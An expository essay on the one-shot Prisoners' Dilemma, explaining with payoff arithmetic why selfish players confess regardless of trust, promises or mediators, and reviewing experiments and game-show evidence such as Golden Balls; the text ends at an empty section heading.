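# Why Selfish Players Cannot Cooperate in a One-Shot Prisoners' Dilemma Unless the Payoffs Change

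## The game, the selfish player and the claim

In game theory, a game is a situation in which what each player receives depends on what the others choose. The Prisoners' Dilemma is a game with two players, who each choose between a cooperative and an uncooperative move without knowing the other's choice. The uncooperative move gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, but two players who both choose it do worse than two who both cooperate. Social scientists use the game as a model of arms races, ecological damage and other situations in which people fail to act for their common good. It is especially popular among lawyers. In *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, McAdams (2008) found 3,051 documents that mentioned it in a database of law journals.

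### The prisoners and their payoffs

The prisoners' dilemma is named after a story. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor makes both the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, the prosecutor convicts both but arranges early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a minor firearms charge. A prisoner who wants to confess must leave a note with the jailer before the next morning, so neither can wait to see what the other does.

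Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting. Game theorists write the four possible payoffs to a player as letters. A player who confesses alone gets T, the "temptation". If both stay silent, each gets R, the "reward", and if both confess, each gets P, the "punishment". A player who stays silent alone gets S, the "sucker's payoff". The game is a Prisoners' Dilemma when T > R > P > S. The arithmetic from here on uses the common values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each cell below, the first payoff belongs to the player who chooses the row.

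| | Column stays silent | Column confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Row stays silent** | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (0, 5) |
| **Row confesses** | T, S (5, 0) | P, P (1, 1) |

In a single round, only the order of the four payoffs matters. McAdams uses prison sentences of zero, one, three and five years, which give payoffs of 0, −1, −3 and −5, but the game is the same. The sizes of the payoffs matter when someone adds them up over several rounds or weights them by probability.

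The game can also describe an ordinary trade. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand a cap over or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If they swap, each gets 2. If neither hands a cap over, each gets 1. If only one does, that player gets 0 and the other, who now has both caps, gets 3. Each player therefore ranks the four outcomes in the same order as the prisoners do.

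One move *strictly dominates* another if it gives its player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing only their own move. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) describes it as a pair that survives an announcement test, in which both players announce their choices at the same moment and neither wants to reconsider. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, confessing strictly dominates silence, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to confess.

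To find a best reply, a player needs some view of what the other will do, unless one of the player's own moves is strictly dominant.

### Selfish players and single rounds

Whether the table describes a real pair of prisoners depends on what they care about. A *material payoff* is what a player receives in money or years of freedom, excluding any feelings about it. *Utility* is a number representing everything the player cares about in an outcome, which may include the other prisoner's fate, a sense of honour or a dislike of informers. A *selfish player* here means one who cares only about their own material payoff, so their utility equals that payoff.

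For most people, material payoffs and utility are not the same. A woman who walks free because her testimony sent her brother to prison has the best material payoff and may well have the worst utility. The forum post *The continued misuse of the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticizes the way the game is usually taught. The table should show utility, but the usual telling fills it with jail terms and leaves the listener to assume that the two are equivalent. Compassion for an accomplice makes a successful betrayal feel less good than the table implies, and makes being betrayed feel a little less bad, since at least one didn't inform on a friend. McAdams notes that prisoners with some altruism may be playing a different game, but that theorists normally assume each prisoner cares only about his or her own sentence.

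The other restriction is that the game is *one-shot*, meaning that the players meet once and nothing that happens to them later depends on what they chose. McAdams gives three reasons why actual defendants would rather go free by staying silent than by confessing. A confession may force the confessor to give up a profitable scheme, such as an illegal price-fixing arrangement that is still running. It also earns the confessor a reputation as a snitch. Finally, the defendant may feel some small altruism towards the partner. The one-shot restriction excludes the first two reasons because they are later consequences of the choice, and the assumption of selfishness excludes the third. The game is deliberately much simpler than any real interrogation because the argument is about what follows from the four payoffs when nothing else is at stake.

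### Where the game came from

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had recruited academics after the Second World War to study military strategy. Nash had just defined his equilibrium, and according to Holt and Roth the two men wanted to show that it would not necessarily predict behaviour well. They persuaded two colleagues, Armen Alchian and John Williams, to play a hundred rounds with unequal payoffs. In the table reproduced in Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, one player's T, R, P and S were 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, while the other's were 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. Both sets keep the order that makes the game a Prisoners' Dilemma. Alchian and Williams often cooperated, although in equilibrium both would have defected in every round.

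The game had no prisoners until Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser at Princeton, made up a story to go with the payoffs. He had seen them on a blackboard at RAND while preparing a talk for psychologists at Stanford. His one-page handout of May 1950, "A Two-Person Dilemma", went unpublished for decades. The economist Rasmusen (2005) recalls being so confused by the varying citations that he wrote to Tucker, who sent him a letter about the handout.

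Tucker's version differs from the one most people know. *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) reproduces his payoffs. If only one prisoner confesses, he receives a reward of one unit and his silent partner pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one, and if neither confesses, both go free. The reward is essential because without it a prisoner would do as well when both stay silent as when he alone confesses, so he would have no reason to confess against a silent partner. Later writers have sometimes let both silent prisoners go free but left out the reward. McAdams found this mistake in several law articles, and also found a judicial opinion in which the lone confessor even serves a year. Under that judge's payoffs, a prisoner who expects his partner to stay silent should do the same, so the game is no longer a prisoners'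 dilemma.

The phrase "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in *Games and Decisions*, by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In their version, a district attorney threatens two suspects with a trumped-up charge such as petty larceny. Many accounts credit Tucker with the name, an error that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a 1983 reprint of the handout under a title that included the phrase. Raiffa had come up with the game independently in 1950, and a game of the same form appears in Nash's doctoral dissertation of that year, as the second of six examples, with no special emphasis.

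### One round and a hundred

Nash commented on a draft of Flood's report on the experiment, and Flood printed part of his comments as a footnote in the final version of 1952. Nash objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people do not test the prediction for one round. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the point, the players' failure to defect in every round does not show that defecting would be irrational in a one-shot game.

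Suppose the game lasts a hundred rounds and the other player follows a rule that Nash described and later writers named "grim", which is to stay silent until the partner confesses and then confess in every remaining round. Against this rule, a player who confesses from the start collects 5 once and then 1 in each of the other 99 rounds, for a total of 104, while a player who stays silent throughout collects 300. Confessing in every round is therefore not a dominant plan for the hundred-round game, although confessing strictly dominates silence in each round taken alone. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022), which uses the same four payoffs, draws this distinction.

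However, the best plan against the grim rule is to stay silent for 99 rounds and confess in the last, for a total of 302, because no round remains in which the other player could retaliate. If both players see this, both confess in round 100. Nothing done in round 99 can then affect round 100, so both confess in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, predicts confession in every round, just as for a single round. Nash doubted that people could carry it through a hundred moves. So even where theory gives the same answer for both games, only the repeated one requires a long chain of reasoning about what the other player will do in later rounds.

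The chain of reasoning cannot start without a known last round. Nash saw this too, and noted that two players who both follow the grim rule are then in equilibrium. Suppose that after every round there is a fixed probability *d* of playing another. Against the grim rule, permanent silence is worth 3/(1 − *d*) on average, and immediate confession is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Silence is worth at least as much as confession when *d* is one half or more. Two entirely selfish players can therefore keep each other silent if they are likely enough to meet again.

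Experiments since then fit Nash's view. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* reports two regularities from games with a fixed number of rounds: players cooperate more at the start when more rounds lie ahead, and they cooperate less as the end approaches. This is roughly what one would expect if people stay silent partly to encourage the other player to stay silent later. Raiffa's own early work also fits this view. In the interview *The Early Statistical Years* (2008), he recalls analysing a game of, say, 20 rounds by writing down how probable he thought various ways of playing were, then using those probabilities to work out his own best play. His beliefs about the other player mattered because his choice in one round could change what the other player did in the next.

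In repeated play, trust, reputation and the threat of retaliation can all give a selfish player a reason to stay silent, and an argument that ignored them would be wrong. The restriction to a one-shot game matters because it removes the later rounds on which these reasons depend.

### The claim

The claim has two parts. First, two selfish players in a one-shot Prisoners' Dilemma cannot both stay silent, although both would prefer that to the outcome they get. Second, only a change in the payoffs can alter what they do.

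The second part of the claim is more ambitious. It implies that promises, shared history, moral teaching and a firm belief that the partner will stay silent make no difference unless they change what a player receives. McAdams explains why in terms of equilibrium. If a game has only one equilibrium, the payoffs settle the outcome, and culture and history can affect behaviour only by changing the payoffs. If it has several, something else must determine which one the players reach. For example, the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had agreed on a day but not a place or time. A majority chose Grand Central Station and nearly everyone chose noon. The payoffs did not favour the station over anywhere else in the city, but his respondents lived in New Haven, and people from New Haven tend to arrive in New York by train at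 Grand Central. This habit influenced their choices without changing anyone's payoffs. According to the claim, no habit could influence two selfish prisoners in this way.

Holt and Roth note that players in innumerable experiments have cooperated at least to some degree. This is consistent with the claim, which covers only players who care solely about their own material payoff and choose whatever brings them more of it. A volunteer who cooperates in a laboratory may not be such a player. But if a theorist can explain every case of cooperation by adding something like a warm feeling to the payoffs, the second part of the claim, "unless the payoffs change", risks becoming true by definition. This problem is most serious when the theorist adds a norm.

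Each of the following cases is an attempt to get two players to cooperate. Some rely on a belief or a commitment: the prisoners trust each other, game-show contestants give their word, a player learns that the partner has already cooperated, or a norm condemns confession. In others, a law forbids confessing, or the players pay each other to stay silent. The last two change the players, first into people who reason identically and then into computer programs that can read each other before they choose.

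## Two prisoners who trust each other: why each still confesses

Suppose Tanya and Cinque have robbed banks together for years, and each is certain that the other won't confess. If both are selfish players, both confess anyway. The proof of this works for every degree of trust, from none to complete.

### The argument by cases

Tanya does not know what Cinque will do, but he has only two moves. If he stays silent, she gets 3 by staying silent too and 5 by confessing. If he confesses, she gets 0 by staying silent and 1 by confessing. She does better by confessing in both cases, so she doesn't need to know what he will do. Cinque has the same payoffs and can reason the same way. Both confess, and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had stayed silent.

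Each player confesses because T > R if the partner stays silent and P > S if the partner confesses. The argument does not use R > P, the inequality that makes both players regret the result. Neither player can act on it, because neither can choose between R and P on their own. Cinque's move determines whether Tanya chooses between T and R or between P and S.

To see what trust does, let *p* be the probability that Tanya gives to Cinque's staying silent. Complete trust is *p* = 1 and complete distrust is *p* = 0. Trust in this sense is only a forecast. Loyalty or affection would change what Tanya wants, and a selfish player has neither. Her expected payoff from a move is the average of its two possible payoffs, weighted by how probable she thinks each is:

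- Silence: *p*R + (1 − *p*)S
- Confession: *p*T + (1 − *p*)P

Subtracting the payoff from silence from the payoff from confession leaves her gain from confessing:

*p*(T − R) + (1 − *p*)(P − S)

The gain from confessing is a weighted average of T − R and P − S. Both are positive, so the gain is positive for every *p*. The inequalities T > R and P > S must be strict, which is why Tucker's story needed its reward for a lone confessor.

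In the running example, silence has an expected payoff of 3*p* and confession 1 + 4*p*, so confessing gains a player 1 + *p*. A player who is sure of betrayal gains 1 by confessing. A player who thinks the partner is equally likely to confess or stay silent expects 1.5 from silence and 3 from confession, a gain of 1.5. With complete trust the gain is 2, twice as much as with complete distrust. As Tanya's trust grows and *p* goes from 0 to 1, her expected payoff rises from 0 to 3 for silence and from 1 to 5 for confession.

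### How trust changes the gain

The two differences in the formula correspond to two motives for confessing. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, treat T − R as the temptation to exploit a partner who cooperates, and P − S as the risk of cooperating with one who defects. As *p* rises, the temptation counts for more and the risk for less. Greater trust therefore raises the gain from confessing if the temptation is larger than the risk, and lowers it if the risk is larger.

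In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* example of two armed robbers, trust lowers the gain from confessing. If both refuse to confess, each serves two years for stealing the getaway car. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves ten. A robber who is sure his partner will stay silent saves two years by confessing, and one who is sure his partner will confess saves five. If he believes his partner will stay silent with probability *p*, his expected gain is 5 − 3*p* years. For these robbers, the ordinary feeling that trust makes confession less attractive is correct, but the gain never falls below two years.

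Trust can also leave the gain from defecting unchanged. When Bill and Rose decide whether to swap caps, Bill's own cap is worth 1 to him, so he gains 1 by keeping it whatever he expects Rose to do. By contrast, in a version from Narahari's lecture notes, *Correlated Strategies and Correlated Equilibrium* (2012), a lone defector gets 6 but mutual cooperation gives each player only 2. The gain from defecting is then four times as large under complete trust as under complete distrust.

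| Game | T, R, P, S | Gain from confessing | No trust | Complete trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 + *p* | 1 | 2 |
| Narahari's version | 6, 2, 1, 0 | 1 + 3*p* | 1 | 4 |
| Bill and Rose's caps | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Armed robbers (years in prison) | 0, −2, −5, −10 | 5 − 3*p* | 5 | 2 |

A player who completely trusts their partner to stay silent gains T − R by confessing, and this gain can be tiny under the game's definition. Suppose a lone confessor went home one day earlier than two silent prisoners would. A selfish player with complete trust would still confess to avoid the extra day, but almost anyone who cared even slightly about their partner would stay silent. When T is only slightly above R, the prediction that players confess therefore depends heavily on their being strictly selfish, and it would be unwise to apply it to real friends.

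### Why no belief makes silence worthwhile

A move is a best reply to a belief if no other move has a higher expected payoff given that belief. The gain formula shows that silence is not a best reply to any value of *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) states that in finite games a move is strictly dominated, possibly by a random mixture of other moves, exactly when no belief about the other players makes it a best reply. Someone who wants a player to choose a move that is not strictly dominated can therefore try to instil a belief that justifies it, but no belief about what the other prisoner will do justifies silence in a Prisoners' Dilemma.

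More information doesn't help either. Anything Tanya learns about Cinque can only rule out some of his possible moves. Confessing beats silence against each of his moves, so it still beats silence against whichever ones remain. A glowing character reference would make her more confident that he will stay silent, but she would still confess.

Tanya could also trust Cinque because she thinks he trusts her, and think so because she believes he expects her to trust him. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out a test for such chains of belief in 1984. A move is *rationalizable* if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other player will do, where that belief allows only moves that are themselves best replies to some belief, and so on without end. In many games a chain like Tanya's passes the test, since each player's best reply is to cooperate if the other is expected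 to. In the Prisoners' Dilemma it fails at the first step, because confessing is Tanya's best reply even if she has an excellent reason to think that Cinque will stay silent.

A player could also choose at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose Tanya stays silent with probability *q*. Her expected payoff is then lower than if she confessed for certain, by *q* times the gain from confessing. In the running example, a one-in-ten chance of silence lowers her expected payoff by (1 + *p*)/10. Whenever *q* is above zero, she can do better by reducing it to zero, so she never stays silent in equilibrium, even when mixed strategies are allowed.

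This is true even in versions of the dilemma where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out, both players can do better by randomising than by always cooperating. With Narahari's payoffs, for example, if each player independently cooperates with probability 2/3, each expects 7/3, more than the 2 they get from certain mutual cooperation. But a player who believes the other will follow this plan can expect 13/3 by defecting for certain.

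### A mediator whom nobody obeys

Suppose that instead of choosing separately, the players consult a mediator, who picks a pair of moves at random, using probabilities that both players know, and privately tells each player only their own move. Neither player has to follow the advice. If each does best by following it when the other does, the mediator's scheme is a *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. This concept is more permissive than Nash equilibrium because it lets the players' moves depend on a shared random event.

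In some games, a mediator can greatly help the players. Narahari describes a game with two equilibria, which pay the players 5 and 1 or 1 and 5, and a third outcome that pays 4 each but is not an equilibrium. Without a mediator, the players can also reach an equilibrium by each tossing a coin, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. A mediator who chooses among the three outcomes with equal probability raises this to 10/3 each, and both players are willing to follow the advice. This works because neither player learns which outcome the mediator has picked unless the advice reveals it, and a player who knew it was the 4-each outcome would want to deviate.

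Now let a mediator try the same with the prisoners. Let *a* be the probability that the mediator advises both to stay silent, and *b* the probability that the mediator advises silence to Tanya and confession to Cinque. When Tanya hears the advice to stay silent, she is willing to follow it only if

*a*(R − T) + *b*(S − P) ≥ 0

In the running example this becomes −2*a* − *b* ≥ 0. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the condition holds only when *a* and *b* are both zero, and the mediator never advises Tanya to stay silent. The same is true for Cinque, so the only advice both will follow is to confess. The condition restates the gain formula, with *a*/(*a* + *b*) as Tanya's trust in Cinque after she is advised to stay silent. She does better by confessing at every level of trust.

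An intermediary with more control over the players does no better unless it can also punish them. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) considers players who delegate their decisions to an intermediary before they learn what it has picked. A player who refuses must choose a move without that information, but the intermediary still plays the move it had picked for the other player. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, the only equilibrium of this kind is still for both to confess. If the intermediary can respond to a refusal, however, it could keep both prisoners silent when both delegate, and confess for Cinque if Tanya refuses. Refusing would then bring Tanya at most 1, while delegating would bring her 3. Neither prisoner trusts the other any more than before, but Cinque's move now depends on whether Tanya delegates.

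### What each player has to know

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each player need only know his or her own payoffs for the proof to work. Game theorists usually also assume that the players are rational, know each other to be rational, know that they know it, and so on, and that each knows how the other values every outcome, but the proof needs almost none of this. Tanya does better by confessing whether she thinks Cinque is a saint or a fool, and even if she has no idea what sentence he faces.

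Trust can matter if one player's payoffs change slightly. Suppose Cinque gets only 2, instead of 5, for confessing alone, while Tanya's payoffs stay the same. He now prefers to stay silent if she does, since 3 is more than 2. If he thinks she will stay silent with probability *p*, his expected gain from confessing is 1 − 2*p*, so he stays silent if he trusts her enough to put *p* above one half. We can predict that he will confess only if we also assume that he knows her payoffs and knows she will choose whatever gives her the higher payoff. He can then work out that she will confess, so he confesses to protect himself. Both still confess, but only because Cinque knows not to trust Tanya. If he didn't know her payoffs, he might wrongly trust her and stay silent, whereas such ignorance cannot keep either player silent in the ordinary Prisoners' Dilemma.

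### The assurance game, where trust decides

There is a well-known game in which trust does what people hope it will do for the prisoners. Game theorists call it the *stag hunt*, after a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can leave the other and catch a hare alone. These are typical payoffs:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
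|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who goes after the stag expects 4*p*, where *p* is now the probability that the partner does the same. Hunting hare yields 3 for certain, so hunting stag is a best reply once *p* reaches 3/4. By the gain formula, the gain from defecting is 3 − 4*p*, which starts at 3 and becomes negative above that point. The only change from the Prisoners' Dilemma is that R is larger than T. A hunter who is sure the partner will hunt stag therefore has no reason to defect, and the only reason to hunt hare is the risk that the partner will do so and leave a lone stag hunter with nothing.

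Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do, so theorists also call this an *assurance game* or a game of trust. If a conversation or a good record of past hunts raises a hunter's trust from 0.6 to 0.8, the expected value of hunting stag rises from 2.4 to 3.2. That is more than the 3 from hunting hare, so the hunter switches to stag. In the running example of the Prisoners' Dilemma, the same increase in trust raises the gain from confessing from 1.6 to 1.8.

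Cooperation is not guaranteed even here. A hunter with no information might treat the partner's two moves as equally likely, and would then expect a payoff of 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare. A very cautious hunter, who considers only the worst outcome of each choice, also takes the hare. Either hunter could use evidence that the partner will hunt the stag.

People who expect trust to save the prisoners often seem to be thinking of the stag hunt, where two hunters might settle for hares because neither is sure the other will help catch the stag. A popular explanation of the prisoners' dilemma is that the police must keep the prisoners in separate rooms, because otherwise they would agree to stay silent and neither would need to fear the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory calls this intuition misleading. The explanation covers the risk of being betrayed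 but omits the temptation to betray, since a prisoner who is convinced that the partner will stick to the bargain can go free by confessing. Television game shows have tested whether actual promises do any better.

It may also explain what two real friends would do. Suppose each would feel guilty enough about betraying a silent partner to take 3 off the value of going free, but would feel no guilt about confessing if the other had also confessed. Measured in utility, T falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. Each friend now stays silent if *p* is above one half. Trust would keep these friends silent, but only because guilt has already changed the payoffs. We can tell which game a person is in by asking what they would do if they were certain that the other would cooperate. A hunter or a guilty friend would cooperate, while a selfish prisoner would confess.

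Some critics think social scientists have been using the wrong game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, among others, object that a "problem of cooperation" with the structure of a true Prisoners' Dilemma would be unsolvable, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. The stag hunt may be a better model where cooperation is difficult but people sometimes manage it. This is a serious objection to many uses of the Prisoners' Dilemma, but not to the proof, which doesn't apply to a stag hunt because T is not greater than R there.

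### The assumptions and what follows from them

The proof rests on four assumptions:

- Each player's utility equals his or her own material payoff.
- The other player's choice does not vary with one's own.
- Silence and confession are the only moves.
- Nothing that happens later depends on the choice.

Laboratory volunteers most obviously fail to meet the assumption about utility. Gächter and colleagues point out that if players cared only about material payoffs, the relative sizes of T, R, P and S would not matter, because defection would be dominant regardless. They tested this in three experiments with 1,993 participants. In one, students and online workers each played eight one-shot games without learning the results between games. In another, each online worker played only one of the eight. Cooperation consistently rose with the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection.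 The risk of meeting a defector had no systematic effect, and a larger temptation reduced cooperation only among people who played several games and could compare them.

So the participants responded most reliably to the difference between R and P, which plays no part in the argument by cases. Many of them may have cared about how the pair did together, in which case they were not selfish players. Or they may have compared only the two outcomes in which both players do the same thing, instead of reasoning by cases, and so did not choose what paid them most. The choices fit either explanation, and under both the proof did not apply to them.

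The assumption that Cinque's choice does not vary with Tanya's is easy to miss because it is built into the notation, which uses the same *p* in her expected payoffs from silence and from confession. If she thought Cinque was more likely to stay silent when she did, perhaps because she believed they reason alike, she would need two different probabilities, and subtracting one expected payoff from the other would no longer give the gain formula.

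Extra moves can also invalidate the proof. Narahari gives his two players the option of signing a binding contract. If both sign, both must cooperate, and if only one signs, that player defects. Signing gives a player the same payoff as defecting if the other hasn't signed, and 2 instead of 1 if the other has. Both signing is therefore an equilibrium, and it gives each player the 2 that they could not otherwise reach. But an extra move need not lead to cooperation. Suppose a player in the running example could refuse to play, which would give both players 2. Refusing is better than confessing if *p* is below 1/4, so trust now affects what the player does. But a player who trusts the other enough to take part still gains by confessing, so two players who trust each other will both take part and then both confess.

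The last assumption is the one-shot restriction, which rules out retaliation and reputation.

Given all four assumptions, only Tanya's own four payoffs and how likely she thinks Cinque is to stay silent can influence her choice. Her trust only sets the weights on two positive numbers, so no change in it can make silence at least as good for her as confessing. A change in the payoffs can, but only if it makes R at least as large as T or S at least as large as P. A promise, a sermon or a shared childhood can therefore get her to stay silent only by changing the payoffs in one of these ways or by breaking one of the four assumptions. The claim that "only payoffs can alter play" follows from the proof, but it leaves out the possibility of breaking an assumption. This omission matters because Narahari's contract produces cooperation without altering any of the original payoffs.

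The prisoners may still need trust after the payoffs change. If T falls below R while P stays above S, they are in an assurance game and need enough trust to reach the better equilibrium. Silence becomes the dominant move only if S also rises above P. A selfish player then stays silent even when certain that the partner will confess.

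## Promises on television game shows

Suppose that the police let Tanya and Cinque talk before they choose, and Tanya promises to stay silent. Nobody will make her keep the promise, and she faces no penalty for breaking it. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. They can still be informative, as Farrell and Rabin showed in *Cheap Talk* (1996). In one of their examples, Susan and Roberto want to eat together but haven't agreed which of three equally good restaurants to go to. Susan says she is going to the second one. Roberto has two reasons to believe her. Her message is *self-signalling* because she would want him to believe it only if it were true. It is also *self-committing* because, if she expects him to believe it, she has a reason to go there.

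Tanya will promise to stay silent whatever she intends to do, as long as the promise has any chance of persuading Cinque to stay silent. His silence raises her payoff from 0 to 3 if she also stays silent, and from 1 to 5 if she confesses. If he believes her and stays silent, she gains 2 by breaking her promise.

If Cinque knows that Tanya is selfish, he learns nothing from her promise to stay silent, because she would make it whether or not she meant to keep it. If he thought there was a 30% chance she would stay silent before she spoke, he should still think so afterwards. Even if he believed her, he would do better by confessing.

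### Agreements that do not enforce themselves

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that promises can be worthless even in a stag hunt, where both players want to keep an agreement if the other will. In Farrell and Rabin's illustration, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter, who has no competition, gets 8. A hunter who plans to catch rabbits therefore still wants the other to hunt stag, and will promise to do the same. The promise is self-committing, because a hunter who is believed wants to keep it, but not self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to break it also wants to be believed. Farrell and Rabin found this argument forceful but suspected that talk would help anyway.

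In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) tested Aumann's argument on 160 people at the University of Manchester. Each person played ten rounds of one of two stag hunts, with a new partner every round. In the first game, a player who chose the safe move got the same payoff whatever the partner did. In the second, that player got slightly more if the partner took the risk, as in Aumann's argument. Without communication, people mostly played safe in both games. In half the sessions, both players could announce their intentions before choosing. When both had announced the risky move, players made that move more than 96% of the time in the first game, but less than 50% of the time in the second. Communication raised the share of pairs who both took the risk from 2% to 70% in the first game and from 5.5% to 18.5% in the second.

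So talk did some good even where Aumann expected none, but a small change in the payoffs made most agreements unreliable.

### Split or steal

The British game show *Golden Balls*, which ITV broadcast from 2007 to 2009, ended with two strangers promising each other things across a table. Four contestants built up a jackpot over several rounds of bluffing and voted two of their number off. The two finalists then talked briefly, and each secretly chose a ball marked "split" or "steal". With a jackpot of X, the payoffs were:

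| | Opponent splits | Opponent steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Split** | X/2, X/2 | 0, X |
| **Steal** | X, 0 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game a *weak* Prisoners' Dilemma because P and S are both zero. Stealing is better than splitting if the opponent splits, but makes no difference if the opponent steals. By the gain formula, stealing gains a player *p*X/2, where *p* is the probability that the opponent splits. For a jackpot of £4,300, that is £2,150 if the opponent is certain to split and nothing if the opponent is certain to steal. *Best Negotiator Ever* (The Big Questions, 2012) points out that giving the players £1 each when both steal would turn the game into a true Prisoners' Dilemma.

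Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, analysed the choices of 574 finalists in 287 of the show's 288 episodes. The median jackpot was £4,300 and the largest £100,150. Finalists chose to split 52.8% of the time overall, about 73% of the time for jackpots of up to £500, and about 45% of the time for medium and large ones. Above £1,500, the rate hardly changed with the amount. A few hundred pounds is a lot by laboratory standards, but it may have seemed little to finalists who had hoped for tens of thousands.

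About half the finalists (53%) explicitly promised to split, and they were about 31 percentage points more likely to split than those who made no such promise. Of the facts about contestants that the researchers examined, an explicit promise was the best predictor of splitting. This is evidence against the view that the finalists were all selfish. Selfish finalists would all have promised, since a promise could only help, and their promises would not have predicted who split.

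However, the promises did not persuade listeners to split. A contestant whose opponent had promised to split was about 8 points less likely to split, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Selfish listeners would be expected to respond this way, since the gain from stealing rises with *p*, but the evidence is weak. Van den Assem and colleagues also estimated how likely each opponent was to split, based on the opponent's background and promises, and found no sign that contestants were more likely to split with opponents who were expected to split.

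This may be because contestants don't care about matching a cooperative opponent, or because they are bad at recognising one. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because contestants did respond to how their opponents had treated them. They were about 21 percentage points less likely to split with someone who had earlier voted to remove them from the show, although only 28 finalists were in this position. Lies told in earlier rounds made no detectable difference, perhaps because everyone regarded them as part of the game.

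A contestant who believed the other player could lose a lot of money, as happened in the game with the largest jackpot. Stephen, a collection agent, and Sarah, a trainee accountant, were playing for £100,150. He swore that he would split. She told him that everyone who knew her would be disgusted if she stole. He split and she stole, so she took the whole jackpot.

### A promise made because somebody asked

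A Dutch show with the same final payoffs produced similar results. *A Public Dilemma* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2006) covers all 69 episodes, which aired in spring 2002. Contestants earned money by answering trivia questions, and the leading player chose an opponent for the final. The two made speeches in turn, then decided whether to share or grab. The median prize was €1,683, more than a typical month's income in the Netherlands.

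The finalists shared 43% of the time overall. They shared 44% of the time when their opponents shared and 42% of the time when their opponents grabbed. So although they had watched each other throughout the show and heard each other's speeches, their decisions were practically independent.

If a finalist had made no promise, the presenter sometimes asked whether he or she would share. This allowed Belot and colleagues to compare volunteered promises with those given under pressure. Contestants who volunteered a promise were 48 percentage points more likely to share. Their later paper on the show, *Promises and cooperation* (2010), put the difference at 50 points. Prompted promises did not predict whether a contestant would share. The presenter asked the question 20 times, and 19 of the contestants said yes.

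Those 19 answers fit the theory of cheap talk well. A finalist who refused to say yes would have seemed to be planning to grab, so finalists said yes whether they meant to share or grab, and the listener learned nothing from it. Volunteered promises were informative because some finalists who meant to grab preferred to talk about something else. Belot and colleagues conclude that people dislike volunteering a lie but may feel little guilt about lying when pressed for an answer.

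This reluctance to make false promises is odd in one respect, because a finalist who intends to grab cannot hurt the opponent financially by lying. The opponent will get nothing whether he or she shares or grabs. In a strict Prisoners' Dilemma, however, a lie can do harm. If Cinque believes Tanya's false promise and stays silent, he gets 0 instead of 1.

As on *Golden Balls*, an opponent's promise had no significant effect on the listener. Belot and colleagues suggest that concern for reputation might explain this. Suppose a player feels shame worth *δ* euros at being seen to grab, and believes the opponent will share a prize of *X* euros with probability *p*. Sharing gives up *pX*/2 euros on average, so the player will share if *δ* is greater than that amount. Sharing is therefore most attractive when the opponent seems likely to grab, and a credible promise makes it more expensive by raising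 *p*. Belot and colleagues also found that a dislike of unequal outcomes could not explain the sharing on its own.

Reputation makes these results harder to apply to the prisoners. The contestants played only once, but people they would meet again were watching, so their choices had later consequences. A contestant who expected to lose could also look gracious by splitting, without giving up any money. In the running example, the same gesture would reduce the player's payoff by 1.

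The evidence on listeners is also mixed. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) examines *Friend or Foe*, an American show on which almost half the contestants cooperated. Contestants who could have watched earlier episodes cooperated when they had reason to expect their opponent to cooperate. Van den Assem and colleagues looked for a similar effect of experience among *Golden Balls* contestants but did not find one.

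### The finalist who said he would steal

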